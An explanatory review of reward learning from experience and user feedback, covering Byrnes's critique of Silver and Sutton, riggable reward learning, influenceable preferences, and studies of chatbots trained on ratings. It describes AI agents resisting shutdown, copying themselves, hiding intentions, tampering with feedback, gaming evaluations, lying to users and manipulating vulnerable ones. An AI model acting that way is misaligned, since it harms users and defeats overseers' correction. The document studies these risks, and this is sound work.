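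Silver and Sutton describe this as a two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the top level and grounded signals at the lower level. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of autonomous learning, and the feedback could "identify and correct any misalignment". They present the idea as a sketch and say other approaches may be possible.

The outer objective is now the user's reported satisfaction. Unlike the worm count, it comes from a person, and the agent can influence what that person sees, feels and reports. It is also a proxy, because people can be satisfied with something that harms them.

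### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan would produce agents that are indifferent to whether people live or die and cooperate only while it suits them.

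The argument starts with ways an agent could maximise the suggested rewards. A sufficiently capable fitness agent could force its user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their sleep. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could copy itself, steal money, and bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to force people to give good feedback, and adding signs of happiness would give it a reason to manipulate those signs.

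Byrnes then considers the two-level version, while noting that the description is vague. Suppose the outer level chooses weights for 100 signals. If every possible combination leads to dangerous behaviour when a powerful agent maximises it, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. Byrnes calls this space of rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that human feedback could also be seen as the agent's overall reward. Byrnes answers that the agent would then have a reason to force or alter the feedback.

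Even a good reward function might not be enough. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by learned values, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though it would feel good, and to alcoholics who in effect edit their own reward by taking medication that makes drinking unpleasant. Such choices may be wise for a person, but a programmer can't easily predict the goals of an agent that does the same. The reward can correct the values only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its reward function.

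Developers currently deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, until agents can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to interfere could hide its intentions while it gathers resources.

Byrnes also warns against taking comfort from the good behaviour of people and today's language models. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and language models take on human tendencies from the text they imitate. An agent that learns almost entirely by reinforcement would get kindness from neither source, so somebody would have to find a reward function that supplied it. Observing kind people would teach the agent how they behave without giving it a reason to care about others.

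The essay considers several possible fixes:

- Preventing agents from acting on bad motives would set developers against increasingly capable opponents.
- Prohibiting each bad strategy would leave the agent to find the nearest one still allowed.
- Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has one yet.

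### Can feedback correct errors in time?

Silver gives the most direct reply in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. Silver discusses the thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver argues that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would detect people's distress as soon as it made too many paperclips and switch to a different combination of signals. Silver adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

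This reply exposes a gap in the snake pit argument. Rewards that are each bad on their own can still work well if something switches between them in time. A house is uncomfortable if its heater is always on or always off, but a thermostat that switches the heater on and off keeps the house at 20 degrees. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on catastrophe likewise applies only to a fixed objective.

A thermostat works because the temperature changes slowly, the house recovers from small errors and the heater can't tamper with the thermometer. Similarly, feedback could correct a fitness agent if the user notices the exhaustion, recovers from it and remains free to complain. These conditions fail in Byrnes's worst cases, where the agent conceals the problem, does something irreversible or controls the user. Silver's reply therefore works for agents that are too weak to do these things or have no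 reason to, but it doesn't explain how to ensure that a more powerful agent has no reason to do them.

Another reply, from a commenter on the essay, is that commercial developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes expects ordinary corrections to fix flagrant lying and cheating in current models, because developers can detect and penalise both. However, developers who can penalise only the cheating they detect would also reward an agent for hiding it.

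The objection is also weaker for an agent that starts as a language model and then learns from experience, since it may keep some of the human tendencies it learned in its original training. Byrnes accepts that these tendencies are some reason for optimism about current models, but saw more ruthless behaviour as reinforcement learning became a larger part of their training. How much of these tendencies would survive years of learning from profit or exam results is an empirical question.

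The agent's behaviour depends on whether it treats the user's feedback as information about its goal or as a quantity to maximise. If it treats feedback as information, it would gain nothing by forcing a compliment, because a forced compliment is poor evidence of what the user wants. Silver and Sutton's sketch does not specify which kind of agent their method would produce, but their footnote about a single overall reward suggests an agent that maximises feedback.

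## Agents that can influence the reward they are learning

Many methods learn a reward first, then train a policy on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do both in the same lifetime. Such an agent's actions can affect what it concludes about its reward, and it may choose actions to influence that conclusion. For example, it might force someone to compliment it. Whether the compliment counts as evidence about the reward depends on how the agent learns.

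### A question for either of two parents

In the paper's main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which career is right. The candidate rewards are R(B), which rewards banking, and R(D), which rewards medicine. Banking is easier, so the child will get a reward of 10 if it learns R(B) and 1 if it learns R(D).

A history h records everything the agent did and observed, which here means whom the child asked and what the parent answered. A *reward-learning process* ρ gives a probability for each candidate reward after every complete history, written P(R | h, ρ). The child's process puts probability 1 on the career that the parent named. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

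V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), summed over all h and R,

where R(h) is the total reward for the whole history. The policy affects both what happens and which reward function judges it.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent merely estimates those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward in each possible environment μ, such that

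P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows, and *riggable* otherwise. The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | The process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
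| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | Each career has a 50% chance whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks its career by picking a parent |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that estimates a fact can't expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. Some unriggable processes are influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that each unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same average learned reward after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

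That equivalence doesn't make unriggable processes safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. Whether or not it does, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that makes the swap earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

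### Choosing what is worse under every reward

As an example of a riggable process, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother loses it 1 point under both rewards.

| Choice | Total under R(B) | Total under R(D) | Reward learned | Total under that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R(B) | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R(D) | 1 |

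The child asks its mother because it compares 9 with 1, even though asking the father is better by 1 point whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, replacing the candidate rewards with certain others makes the best policy do it, even though the structure of the learning stays the same.

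### Learning from what would have happened

One remedy uses a counterfactual. If an agent must maximise whatever reward appears in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise the reward that people would have put there had they never switched it on, its own note tells it nothing. More generally, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines the right reward as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

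P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), summed over all h.

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on a small grid with money one step from the start, a stethoscope one step the other way, and a parent on either side. The money was worth 10 under R(B), the stethoscope was worth 1 under R(D), and each step cost 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave each reward a probability of one half. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the true reward.

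| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Return by its own estimate | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a coin toss | Ask the father, who is closer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

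In the first case, the standard agent already knows its mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them. As long as it doesn't ask, it values the money at half of 10.

The counterfactual method needs a default policy that leads to good instructions, and an agent that can work out what would have happened under that policy. Someone also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to use.

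The other remedy, an algebraic one, adds a correction to the learned reward after each action so that its average stays what it would be under the default policy. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. The average must then stay at R(B). If the child asks its father, "banker" leads to 1.5R(B) − 0.5R(D), and "doctor" leads to 0.5R(B) + 0.5R(D). These average to R(B), but a child whose father says "banker" would now lose reward for doing well at medicine, even though neither parent asked for that penalty.

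Both remedies conflict with letting users correct an agent's reward while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify along the way will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. Decoupled feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the agent can change what people report.

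### When the person's preferences change

In theory, an assistance game is uninfluenceable, because the person's goal stays fixed and the assistant only estimates it. But real preferences change, and an assistant can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to help her eat well. She might end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier.

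Their model, the *dynamic reward MDP*, adds a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning whatever affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R(θ), and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world. Treating θ as part of the state would not settle which θ's reward function should be used to evaluate each step.

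Suppose a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. The best policy under Bob's original reward function is never to show him such content, but under his reward function as a believer it is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when, as here, no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

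*Real-time reward* judges each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Showing three conspiracy theories in a row then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over three or more steps the best policy is to keep showing them. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to optimising this objective.

*Final reward* scores everything by the person's preferences at the end. It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because Bob approves once he is converted and his earlier objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human comparisons, since people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

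*Initial reward* uses the preferences the person started with. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one and convert him again if he changes his mind. Using initial preferences can also push people away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though he would later rate that life at −10 per step.

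Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives:

| Objective | How it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have had at each step without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still turns Derek into a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Maximises real-time reward without altering how preferences would have evolved | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
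| Myopic | Considers only the current step | Limits what the agent can achieve, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | Uses one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Requires every possible version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, then picks a policy that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off | In Bob's case, allows only inaction |

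Natural shifts relies on a counterfactual much like the one in the envelope, but Derek's case shows that an agent can still exert influence even when that influence is excluded from the standard used to judge it.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans is only a partial fix. An agent trained over five steps can't learn a form of influence that takes ten, and it has less time to gain reward from the forms it can learn. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems in which influence is irreversible, that if the influenced person can give a higher average reward, real-time reward makes influence optimal over a long enough horizon. But a recommender with a short horizon will choose clickbait, because it earns clicks immediately and loses trust only later. A recommender with a longer horizon may not, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

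The mathematics alone can't show which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers would also describe a student who disliked his first music lesson and came to love playing, and in that case many people would want the system to persist. The difference depends partly on how the change comes about. Someone might welcome being persuaded by a good argument but not by flattery, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't express such preferences directly. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each one changes, and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of which preferences count.

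### Language models trained on user feedback

An agent that maximises feedback has a reason to find out what earns it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents' behaviour in an OpenAI evaluation seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when the feedback comes from users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

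- With users tempted by drugs, violence or theft, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- With users unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

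The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, which they concede is unrealistic for most people, so they reran the drugs, violence and theft setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible.

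Such a model is hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings were complete, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

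The experiment shows that a training method can find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists, but it does not measure how many real users would reward such behaviour. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but warns that they could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

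Evidence from real users concerns milder behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart but do so for only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, and the heavier weight reduced helpfulness more.

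When trained too hard to maximize the predicted reward, the chatbot began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so a warm farewell raised the predicted reward without improving the answer. Before this training, the reward model had seemed very accurate, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on it. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because users rarely reward them.

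*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chatbots for social conversation, reports similar problems with models that predict whether the user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Users often give a thumbs-up after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. Flattery is common at the end of conversations, when users also tend to give their ratings. The predictor can also score a reply highly because the user was already in a good mood. The developers concluded that these predictors should not be used directly as a reward and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

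In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used automated tools to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

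Training on those ratings could reinforce the behaviour, although the ratings don't show that Claude learned it that way, and users who leave ratings may not be typical. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply in tests on artificial prompts, so it didn't offer reliable protection.

High ratings might also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. But a thumbs-up records only what the user thinks at the time, and some users expressed regret after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, with phrases like "it wasn't me".
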